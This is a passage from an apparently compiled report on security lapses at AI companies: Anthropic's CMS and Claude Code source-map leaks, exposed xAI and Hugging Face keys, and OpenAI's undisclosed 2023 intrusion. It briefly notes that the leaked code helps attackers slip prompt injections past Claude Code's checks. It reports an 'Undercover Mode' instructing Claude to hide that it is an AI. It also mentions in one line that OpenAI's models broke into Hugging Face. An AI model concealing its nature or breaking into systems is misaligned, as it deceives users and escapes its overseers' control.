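Microsoft confirmed the basic facts of its case, but the evidence about DeepSeek comes almost entirely from Wiz. Fortune (2025), for example, attributed its description of the database to the firm. Wiz is unlikely to have the main facts wrong, because it published the exact addresses, which were on DeepSeek's own domain, and the database was closed soon after Wiz sent its warnings. However, outsiders cannot check how sensitive the logs were.

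ChatGPT users saw one another's information, so that leak was a breach under Verizon's definition as well as an incident. In the Microsoft and DeepSeek cases, Wiz's researchers are the only outsiders known to have looked at the data. Microsoft investigated for almost two months and concluded that its customers had faced no risk, but it did not say whether anyone else had used the link. It may not have been able to tell. Wiz pointed out that Azure records the use of such tokens in detail only if the owner turns on logging for each storage account, at extra cost.

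Luttwak told Satter that DeepSeek's data had been "so simple to find", which makes it plausible that others found it before Wiz but doesn't prove that anyone did. Criminals and intelligence agencies can scan the internet just as Wiz did. Frontier developers were still making this kind of mistake in 2026, when Anthropic left a store of unpublished content open to the public.

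## Anthropic's two accidental publications of March 2026

Anthropic learned twice in one week that it had put private material on the public internet. On Thursday, March 26, 2026, Fortune magazine told the company that the public could read unpublished files from its website. The following Tuesday, March 31, a security researcher announced that the latest update to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, exposed the tool's source code.

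### The open content store

Anthropic keeps the text, images and documents for its website in an outside company's content management system. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that anyone with some technical knowledge could query this system without logging in. Uploaded files were public unless staff marked them private, which they had apparently forgotten to do for some files. Close to 3,000 of the files had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages.

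That count came from Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge whom Fortune asked to review the material. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX had found the documents separately. Many of the files were discarded banners and logos. Others included details of an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft blog post announcing an unreleased model, Claude Mythos.

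*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described Mythos as Anthropic's most powerful model so far and far ahead of any other at cyber tasks. The draft warned that such models would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and set out a plan to give defenders early access. When Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. Anthropic lost control of its announcement through the lapse, but nobody gained access to Mythos as a result. Outsiders later accessed a preview version without permission.

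The most detailed technical account is *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, on the programmer's website iter.ca. The addresses of images on Anthropic's site contained the identifier of its account with Sanity, the CMS supplier. By default, Sanity lets anyone read an account's published content so that visitors' browsers can load it directly. Anthropic's own server instead fetched the content and built the pages, so the company could have switched off public access without breaking anything.

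The site's owner infers that somebody at Anthropic marked the Mythos post as published in the CMS before the website had a page for it, and that an outsider monitoring the store noticed. According to the post's record, Anthropic created and last edited it on March 13, so it may have been readable for 13 days. It is unclear how long the other files had been open.

Anthropic needed two attempts to close public access to the store. After hearing from Fortune, it stopped the public from searching for and retrieving the files, and it seems to have deleted the draft. But Sanity keeps old versions of documents, for a year by default on business accounts. Anyone with permission to read a document can also read its earlier versions, so the owner of iter.ca could still open the deleted draft. They emailed Anthropic about this at 10 p.m. on March 26. Anthropic replied nine minutes later, and by the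 next morning it had turned off all access without a login.

Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS configuration". It said the material consisted of early drafts and did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its core infrastructure. The public default made such an error very likely, however. Staff who remember to mark private files 99 times out of 100 will still expose about 30 out of 3,000. These errors are also hard to notice because nothing looks wrong, whereas under a private default a forgotten setting leaves a picture missing from a web page, which somebody soon notices.

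### How a source map revealed Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's models. Much of its value lies in its "harness", the software that gives the model a list of the tools it can use and the rules it must follow. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry of software packages, so every customer receives a copy of the code, but in a form that is very hard for people to read.

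Anthropic's programmers write the original code in a language called TypeScript, with descriptive names and explanatory comments. Before release, a program called a bundler combines the files, removes the comments and shortens the names, so that "monthlyInvoiceTotal" might become "a". This makes the program smaller but faults harder to trace, because an error report may give only a position, such as character 48,210 of line 1. A source map is a file that translates such a position back into the original file and line. It can also contain the complete text of the original files, so that programmers can read the relevant code while looking for a fault. Customers do not need this text to run the program.

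Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map of 59.8 megabytes. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found it and posted about it on X. The map led to about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. According to *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, by the security company Trend Micro, the map itself contained the original code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. Both may be right. If strangers could download that archive, it was the second data store Anthropic had left open within a week.

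Two default settings contributed to the mistake. Bun, which Anthropic uses to build Claude Code, creates source maps unless a programmer turns them off, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explained. npm publishes every file in a project that the programmer has not excluded, according to NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*. Changing one setting in either program would have kept the source map out of the published package.

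NodeSource and others blamed the source code leak on a known bug in Bun. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affects a part of Bun that Claude Code does not use (AkitaOnRails, *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside*, 2026). Sumner was not neutral, since Anthropic owns Bun, but his explanation was specific enough for other programmers to check.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a different cause. He wrote that there was a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated", ITPro reported. Lean Blog (2026) noted that Cherny blamed the process rather than the person who made the mistake, and that Anthropic fired nobody.

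### Was it a security breach?

Anthropic called the publication "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, pointed out that the package did not contain Claude's model weights either. Thousands of programmers went through the code, so a working password or key would probably have been found quickly. Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, wrote that the map did include the addresses of internal databases. An attacker could use these addresses to locate the databases but would need more than that to get into them.

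Anthropic's description is accurate if a breach requires an intruder. Under Verizon's definition, which requires only that an unauthorised party obtained the data, both March cases were breaches. Human error may explain how the map got into the package, but not why Anthropic's release process let it through. Paz told Nolan that somebody had probably taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, its normal safeguards could not catch a file that should never have been published, which is more worrying than one employee's shortcut.

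Such a check takes little effort, because npm has a command that lists a package's contents in seconds without publishing it. A short script could read that list and block publication if it contains a source map. A stricter script would block any file missing from an approved list, which would also catch kinds of files that nobody had thought to forbid.

Xie built a tool of this kind, called VibeGuard, and tested it on eight small projects, one of them a replica of the Claude Code mistake. VibeGuard issued ten warnings about the replica, two of them critical, and blocked its release under all three of the tool's policies. Xie designed the tool after the leak and planted the faults, so the test cannot show how well VibeGuard would work on real software. But it does confirm that a few simple rules would have stopped the Claude Code release.

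The check has to run just before publication. The build process normally creates source maps, so a scan of the code that programmers write may miss them.

Xie also linked the leak to Anthropic's reliance on AI to write its software. Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all his contributions to Claude Code, and Xie argued that coding assistants are good at adding things but seldom check that something is absent. Xie's explanation is plausible, but there is no public evidence that Claude wrote the faulty packaging settings, and Cherny's remark about a manual step suggests that a person was at least partly responsible. Anthropic said its AI tools did not cause the CMS exposure.

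### The same mistake a year earlier

Nolan reported that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic had withdrawn that version. The developer CodePawl wrote in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* that source maps caused that leak too. After Anthropic removed the package, someone reportedly recovered the code from a text editor's undo history.

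GitHub (2025) published Anthropic's March 2025 copyright complaint about copies of Claude Code. The complaint does not explain how the code leaked, but its timing fits the reports. CodePawl counted the 2026 leak as at least the third and InfoQ described it as "reportedly the third instance", but Axios counted two. The evidence for a third is thin, but even two leaks make human error a poor excuse, because Anthropic knew after February 2025 that its packages could reveal the source code and had 13 months to add a check.

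### Copies and takedowns

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 promptly, but by then programmers had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright complaint, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

The number was so large because GitHub disables a repository and all its copies if together they number more than 100 and the complainant alleges that all or most of them infringe to the same extent. Anthropic made that allegation. The next day it asked GitHub to restore everything except the main repository and 96 named copies, leaving its complaint in place against 97 repositories, about 1.2% of those GitHub had disabled.

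PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one of the developers affected, who goes by Theo, had no leaked code in his repository, only a small change of his own. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the complaint an abuse of copyright law and said it was illegal. Anthropic's quick retraction suggests carelessness more than bad faith. But the company had reason to foresee the result, because GitHub had removed a network of 438 repositories in response to its 2025 complaint, which made the same allegation.

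Takedowns also do little against rewritten versions. A project called Claw-Code set out to reproduce the tool in other programming languages, and by April 2 more than 142,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it, according to AkitaOnRails. Copyright protects the code that a programmer writes but not the ideas behind it. Companies that want to copy a program's behaviour safely have one team study the original and write a description, and a second team work only from that description. Claw-Code's makers acknowledged studying the leaked code directly, which leaves them more open to a legal challenge.

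### What competitors and attackers gained

The code gave competitors a view of Anthropic's plans. Axios reported that it contained dozens of features the company had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away and a way for Claude to learn from its previous sessions. The code also revealed a defence against distillation. Claude Code could request that Anthropic's servers add descriptions of fake tools to its traffic, which would spoil the data for anyone recording it to train a rival model. Rivals who know about the fake tools can try to filter them out.

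Some programmers thought that Anthropic had lost little. One programmer quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the released program already contained Claude Code's instructions to the model in readable form and the rest of the code in compressed form. Outside developers had reverse-engineered earlier versions. However, the original names and comments make the code much easier to understand, and Anthropic had left some of the unreleased features out of the public version, so the plans were probably the greater loss. Claw-Code shows that people used the leaked code, but not that Anthropic lost customers.

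The leak was also embarrassing because Anthropic had built a safeguard against leaks through its employees' public contributions but had no effective one in its release process. The leaked code included this safeguard, an "Undercover Mode" for Anthropic employees who contribute to public software projects. It instructs Claude not to mention internal codenames or unreleased models, or reveal that it is an AI.

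Trend Micro found that within 24 hours, criminals were exploiting the publicity by setting up GitHub pages that offered the "leaked" code. Some of these pages appeared near the top of Google's results. The downloads installed Vidar, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro identified 104 repositories with related keywords that were created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malicious software.

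The leaked code itself played no part in these attacks. Trend Micro believes the same group had been using fake versions of more than 25 products as bait since February. The Claude Code version still attracted victims later in April, according to Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*. A summary under the same title on jacobsantos.pages.dev reported at least 533 downloads of one malicious file, though not everyone who downloads a file opens it.

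Attackers may get more from the code in the long run. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI model will read. Someone who knows where Claude Code checks for such instructions has a better chance of getting past the checks. Trend Micro warned of this danger and said the code also makes it easier to search for flaws, but it did not report any attack that relied on the leaked code. Its article also promotes its own product for controlling AI agents.

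A supply-chain attack by outsiders coincided with the leak but was unrelated to Anthropic's packaging mistake. For about three hours on March 31, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code depends on. InfoQ warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code in those hours might have received one.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic fixed the CMS by removing public access, so a forgotten setting on one file should no longer expose that file. The changes to Claude Code's release process are harder to assess. Cherny said his team had improved the automation and had "a couple more" improvements on the way, but he did not describe them. InfoQ noted in April that Anthropic had given no details of its remedies beyond withdrawing the affected versions.

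Fortune (2026) reported that by June several copies of Claude were reviewing the team's code before a human approved it, and that Cherny said they caught "pretty much every bug". Code review could still miss a repeat of the March mistake. The source map does not exist until Bun builds the program, so a reviewer would have to notice that a line excluding it was missing. A check on the finished package would find the map itself.

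## Keys published by mistake: xAI and the wider pattern

Anthropic said that its Claude Code leak exposed no credentials. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more serious problem a year earlier, when an employee and then a US government worker each published a key that gave access to dozens of the company's private models.

### How a key gets into public code

The quickest way to give a program its API key is to type the key into the code or into a settings file next to it, often called ".env". Most programmers keep their work in Git, which stores a snapshot of the project, called a commit, each time they record a change. If they upload the project to a public GitHub page and forget to exclude the settings file, they publish the key too.

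Deleting the key afterwards removes it only from the latest version. Anyone can still open the older versions, and other people may have copied the whole project. Language models trained on public code may also have memorised the key. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, produced keys for DeepSeek or Google services. The researchers found every one of those keys on GitHub, but for ethical reasons did not test whether they still worked.

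Programmers can publish keys by mistake even when they have kept them out of their code. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined about 10 million websites as a browser receives them. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Most were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those exposures were in files assembled by a bundler. In several cases the programmer's code only referred to a private setting, and the build software replaced the reference with the key. A scan of the original code would have missed these keys, just as it could have missed Anthropic's source map.

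### How scanners find keys, and why deletion is not enough

Many services begin their keys with a fixed sequence of characters, such as "hf_" for Hugging Face. A scanner searches public files for these patterns and can then test a key with a harmless request, such as asking which account it belongs to. Criminals can use the same method to find working keys.

Testing matters because pattern matching alone is unreliable. The software that Demir and colleagues used flagged about 2 million strings, of which fewer than 0.1% were working keys. Nearly all the false alarms came from its pattern for GitHub keys, which also matches many harmless codes. OpenAI's keys are more distinctive. The software flagged 1,037, of which 181 worked. The others looked genuine but no longer worked.

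A key works until it expires or the service that issued it revokes it, so deleting it from a web page does not disable it. When Demir and colleagues warned the owners of the keys they had found, the number still visible on websites fell by 50% within two weeks, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Some owners may have thought that deletion was enough. Others used the same key in other programs and would have had to replace it in each one.

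Some services automatically revoke their own keys when those keys appear in public code. GitHub does this, and it also tries to block uploads that contain keys in formats it recognises. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get past that block. GitGuardian sells software for finding exposed keys. It also scans public GitHub code and emails programmers for free when it finds a key, which it did 2.5 million times in 2025.

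### The xAI key that worked for two months

One of those emails went to an xAI employee on March 2, 2025. GitGuardian's scanner had found an xAI key in an .env file that the employee had just uploaded. The employee's address ended in "x.ai", but nobody at GitGuardian looked into the alert, which was one of hundreds of similar ones the system sent at around the same time. Almost two months later Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, found the key independently and wrote about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian checked the key and found it still worked.

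On May 1, the reporter Brian Krebs wrote on his website that the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). They included an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok, a research model, and models called "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told Krebs that xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

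Fourrier's inference is reasonable, but it may be based on little more than the models' names. GitGuardian wrote that it could "only speculate" about the training data, because it had stopped investigating once it saw what the key gave access to. If Fourrier was right, a stranger might have obtained confidential engineering information by asking the models careful questions.

GitGuardian's marketing chief also told Krebs that an attacker might alter the models or plant malicious code, but her company's published findings describe only using the models, not changing them or copying their weights. Caturegli saw no sign that the key exposed users' data. Nobody has shown that a stranger used the key for harm. xAI's records might show whether anyone did, but the company did not respond to Krebs.

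GitGuardian took several hours to find someone at xAI to notify. Many companies list a security contact in a standard website file called security.txt, but xAI had none, and the one on X, Musk's social network, had expired in January 2024. GitGuardian wrote to xAI's safety address at 11 a.m. Eastern time on April 30. Twelve hours later, xAI asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through HackerOne, a website that handles reports of security flaws and pays rewards for them. A few hours after that, the code disappeared from GitHub and the key stopped working. xAI did not tell GitGuardian that it had fixed the problem.

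The key therefore worked for about 60 days after the first warning, but for less than a day after xAI's security staff heard of it. GitGuardian criticised xAI for referring it to HackerOne, which could have delayed the fix by days. But most of the delay happened because the first warning went to a single employee, who either missed it or did not act on it. GitGuardian can hardly follow up millions of emails by hand. xAI was better placed to prevent the delay, because it knew what its keys looked like and could have searched public code for them. It could also have made its keys expire after 30 days, which would have ended the exposure by early April.

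### A second xAI key

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a program to GitHub that contained another xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, including one xAI had created four days earlier. GitGuardian spotted the key, Caturegli emailed Elez, and the code soon disappeared from GitHub. The key still worked when Krebs published his article the next day.

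Krebs did not establish when xAI revoked the second key or why a government employee had it. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining DOGE. The article also described the person behind the first leak as a DOGE employee, probably by mistake, since Krebs's earlier report and the employee's email address both suggest that the person worked at xAI.

Caturegli told Krebs that repeated leaks of this kind were a sign of "deeper negligence and a broken security culture". Two leaks are weak evidence about a whole company's culture, but they suggest that xAI was not applying the rule of least privilege, because few programs need access to 50 models. A key restricted to the one or two models that Elez's program used would have exposed far less. xAI had ten weeks after the first leak to introduce such limits.

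### Hugging Face tokens in 2023

Researchers had shown well before the xAI leaks how much access a published key could give. In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face's access keys, which the site calls tokens. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of each search, so the researchers ran a separate search for each pair of letters that could follow the tokens' prefix, "hf_". They then used Hugging Face's own service to check which tokens were valid, who owned them and what they allowed.

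*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reported 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these, 655 allowed their holder to change files as well as read them, including 77 that allowed this in an organisation's account. The researchers could have replaced Meta's Llama 2, a model with millions of downloads, with a malicious version. An attacker could have done much the same to the models in Microsoft's open storage account.

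To demonstrate the exposure, Lasso went further than Wiz had with DeepSeek's database. It created an empty project called "test" in Meta's account and downloaded a private Microsoft model. The download worked because Hugging Face had retired an older type of token without fully disabling it, so anyone who slightly altered the site's software could still use one to read files. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it. Meta, Google and Microsoft revoked their exposed tokens the day they heard from Lasso, whereas xAI's first key stayed active for two months because the warning never reached the right people.

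### The Hugging Face Spaces incident of 2024

Developers who follow the usual advice to keep keys out of code and in a protected store can still be at risk. Hugging Face offers such a store for Spaces, its service for running AI applications. On May 31, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) reported that the company had detected unauthorised access to Spaces that week and suspected that someone had read some of the stored keys.

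Hugging Face revoked some of the tokens in the store, emailed their owners and advised everyone else to replace their keys. It could not revoke keys to other companies' services, so the keys' owners had to. The company also hired outside investigators and informed the police and data protection authorities. In its statement, it did not say how the intruder got in or how many customers were affected. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a study of how AI programs handle keys, points out that the statement does not establish that the intruder took or misused every key, so the word "theft" would overstate the evidence.

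Flaws in Gradio, software that many Spaces applications use, were one possible route at the time. Researchers had reported them in December 2023, and Hugging Face had fixed them within days. But each application kept the Gradio version its owner had chosen, so outdated ones could still reveal their stored keys in June 2024. In *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024), republished by Security Boulevard, the researchers say they have "no idea" whether anyone used this route. Hugging Face blocked the known attacks within a week of the researchers' second report.

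Hugging Face also said it had become better at finding and cancelling leaked tokens, but later research suggests that many keys still escaped notice. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face and two similar sites, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. The scan found 3,418 different keys written into 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of the total. Hugging Face's own scanner had missed many of these keys. The official account of Replicate, one of the other two sites, had left a Hugging Face token in an application that people used as a template, so the token also appeared in 76 other applications.

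### Wiz's study of 50 AI companies

In November 2025 Wiz, which had found the Microsoft and DeepSeek exposures, looked for keys that leading AI companies had published by mistake. It started with the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private companies that includes Anthropic, and left out the few with no presence on GitHub. It searched old commits, deleted copies of projects, automatically generated logs and short code snippets. It also searched the personal accounts of employees and other contributors, like the one where xAI's employee had left the first key.

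Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the companies, or roughly 30. At one unnamed company, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys belonging to that company's employees exposed the training data for many of its models. Wiz named two companies with leaks, ElevenLabs and LangChain, and said both had fixed them promptly.

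The 65% is the share of companies with at least one leak, so it partly reflects how much code their staff publish. If each public project had a 0.5% chance of containing a key, the rate Gu and colleagues found for applications, a company whose staff have 200 such projects would have about a 63% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Size doesn't fully explain the leaks, though. Wiz found one at a company with no public projects of its own and 14 members on GitHub, but none at a company with 60 projects and 28 members.

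Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply, and many of the companies it contacted had no official channel for such reports. A company that doesn't reply may still act. Demir and colleagues got an email through to 1,729 website owners and received only 70 personal replies, about 4%, yet half of the keys disappeared from the websites. xAI also revoked its first key without telling GitGuardian. But a researcher who gets no reply cannot tell whether to keep trying.

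Two months before the study, *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed* (Sukonik and Ghalleb, 2025) advertised Wiz's product for finding exposed keys. The study's claim that ordinary scanners miss the deeper leaks helps to sell that product. Outsiders cannot check the 65% figure because Wiz did not name most of the companies, but the university-led studies support the study's broader claim that working keys are easy to find.

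### Newer counts

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new keys and passwords in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits rose by 43%, so the average commit was slightly less likely to contain one. The total included 1,275,105 for AI services, an increase of 81%, probably because far more people were using those services. GitGuardian found 6,273 xAI keys, more than six times as many as in 2024, and most presumably belonged to customers.

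These totals depend heavily on how GitGuardian counts. Its previous annual report gave 23.8 million for 2024, which would make the increase 21% instead of 34%. GitGuardian presumably recounted the earlier year with newer methods. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that the total varies with what a scanner recognises and how it treats duplicates, and that finding a key does not prove it works.

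GitGuardian also found keys in 3.2% of the commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It warned against blaming the tool, because people decide what to upload. More than half of the programmers active on GitHub in 2025 were new that year, and beginners may both rely more on AI assistants and make more mistakes with keys.

Criminals use keys they find this way. Demir and colleagues cite Uber's 2016 breach, in which attackers used a key they found in code on GitHub to reach the data of 57 million people. Exposed Hugging Face tokens also contributed to the July 2026 intrusion at that company, and in another case somebody stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Keys can stay usable for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

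## The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the decision not to disclose it

In early 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its employees and its board but kept the intrusion from the public. The public learned of it more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it on July 4, 2024.

### What the intruder reached

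The newspaper's report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. They said the intruder took the details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, but did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

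OpenAI then confirmed the outline of the incident. Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) reports that the company said it had found and fixed the underlying security issue, that the intruder was a private individual with no government ties, and that the incident had not affected its source code repositories. OpenAI has not publicly explained how the intruder got in, how long they stayed, which discussions they read or who noticed. The security issue could have been a software flaw or an account without two-factor authentication.

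Even without source code or model weights, a forum discussion of why an experiment failed could save a rival the expense of repeating it. But the danger to the public was probably small. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times in 2024 that even the theft of her own company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm.

### Why OpenAI kept quiet

According to the two anonymous sources, OpenAI's executives decided not to announce the intrusion publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government.

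By contrast, when a ChatGPT bug leaked customer data that spring, OpenAI published a technical explanation within four days. It apparently felt obliged to tell the public about the loss of customers' information but not about the loss of its own. Many companies would do the same, but OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can, so even people who had never used its products had an interest in how well it guarded its work.

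OpenAI's belief that the intruder acted alone was a weak reason not to call the FBI. "No known ties" means only that OpenAI had found none, and a state can buy secrets from a private individual afterwards. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with attacks on other companies, which OpenAI could not do by itself. Reporting the intrusion to investigators would not have required making it public. OpenAI may have had good evidence of who the intruder was, but it has not published any.

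Some employees were less reassured than the executives and worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign adversary such as China could too, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the worried employees, had joined the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. That year he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important methods.

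In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*), he said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said the board pressed the company's leaders about security, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He also said an HR official told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

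It is unclear which incident Aschenbrenner meant. The New York Times took it to be the forum intrusion and wrote that he sent the memo afterwards. But OpenAI said it had dealt with that intrusion and told its board about it before he joined the company. If so, the intrusion cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. He may have misremembered the order of events or learned about the intrusion late. Otherwise, OpenAI had another serious security incident in 2023 that it has not described publicly. A footnote in the interview transcript rules out an item previously linked there but does not identify the incident.

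OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was not clear what they had leaked.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security on the way to AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said colleagues often did this, and he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. The company had already publicly mentioned a similar four-year timetable, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* noted.

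Aschenbrenner said OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who received the document and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders. He said a lawyer had also asked about his loyalty to the company and his conduct in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for the board to resign. He said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning".

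OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security.

These accounts may partly overlap. OpenAI could have dismissed Aschenbrenner over the document and counted his earlier warning against him when it chose the penalty. It might then argue that it punished him for going over his managers' heads, not for his concerns, a defence that Patel raised in the interview. Even so, the memo would have contributed to his dismissal. Going over managers' heads would also be an odd thing to punish here, because a board's job is to supervise managers, and it can hardly do so if employees may not tell it about weak security.

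Aschenbrenner gave up close to $1 million in shares because he refused to sign an agreement that came with them, which suggests that he valued being able to speak. He also had reasons to want attention, since he was starting an AI investment firm and published a long series of essays on AGI the day the interview came out. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi cautioned that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story, although OpenAI had not replied to it in more than a week.

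Former colleagues later gave mixed accounts of him. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reported that some found him abrasive. Two people said that at a party they had heard him tell the head of another AI company how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied it, and Goldman wrote that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal.

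### Should OpenAI have disclosed the intrusion?

A developer that explains how an intruder got in lets others look for the same weakness. OpenAI has since accepted part of this argument. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says that when the company finds threats against itself, such as a recent campaign of deceptive emails to its employees, it shares the attackers' methods with other AI developers. There is no public sign that it did so in 2023, when other developers could have used the information to check their own messaging systems.

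Customers also need such information to decide what to entrust to a developer. A company that sends OpenAI its source code would want to know that an intruder had read OpenAI's internal messages, even if the intruder took no customer data.

US lawmakers made a similar argument on behalf of the government in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), they warned of serious implications for national security and said that Congress and the American people "need to know what occurred". They asked OpenAI to release its logs and say when it first learned of the incident.

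When disclosure is voluntary, the company with the most to lose from bad publicity decides whether to disclose an incident. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, an article about researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Nolan (2026) wrote that AI developers alone still decided what the public learned about their safety incidents.

The usual argument against disclosure, that it helps attackers, justifies a delay until the company has fixed the flaw and preserved its records, but not 15 months of silence. Attackers can use a detailed description of an open flaw to exploit it, and even a vague announcement can warn an intruder to destroy evidence. OpenAI seems not to have been very worried about this danger, since it told its staff, who then numbered in the hundreds, and neither of the newspaper's sources gave fear of helping attackers as a reason for the silence.

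OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the intrusion publicly, since US notification laws mainly protected personal data and the company was privately held. When disclosure is optional, a company that discloses takes a risk that its silent rivals avoid. OpenAI's emails about the ChatGPT bug, for example, counted against it in Italy. Common Dreams reported that in 2026 some observers praised OpenAI for being frank about the Hugging Face incident, but David Krueger, founder of the campaign group Evitable, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

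A short notice would have met most of these objections. Once it had fixed the flaw, OpenAI could have announced that an intruder had read internal technical discussions and that customers' data was safe. It would not have needed to explain how to repeat the attack. The notice would have caused some embarrassment, but probably less than OpenAI suffered when a newspaper reported the intrusion first.

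### How secure was OpenAI at the time?

The intrusion alone is weak evidence about OpenAI's defences. The company detected it at some point and traced the cause, and the intruder seems not to have got from the messaging system to the models. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told The New York Times that the company had begun investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

In written testimony to a US Senate committee in September 2024, former OpenAI employee William Saunders (2024) said there had been "long periods of time" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

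Saunders was describing what insiders could do, but an outsider who took over one of those engineers' accounts might have been able to do the same. Nothing public shows whether the intrusion fell within one of those periods. If it did, lack of skill or interest, rather than strong defences, may have kept the intruder from the models. Saunders and Aschenbrenner agreed that OpenAI put other things before security, though both were critics of the company by then.

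The week the intrusion became public, Fortune (2024) also reported that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted. OpenAI distributed the app through its own website, so it did not have to meet the App Store's security requirements. The company soon fixed the flaw. The flaw suggests haste in releasing products, but does not show how well OpenAI guarded its research a year earlier.

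### What OpenAI tightened in 2025

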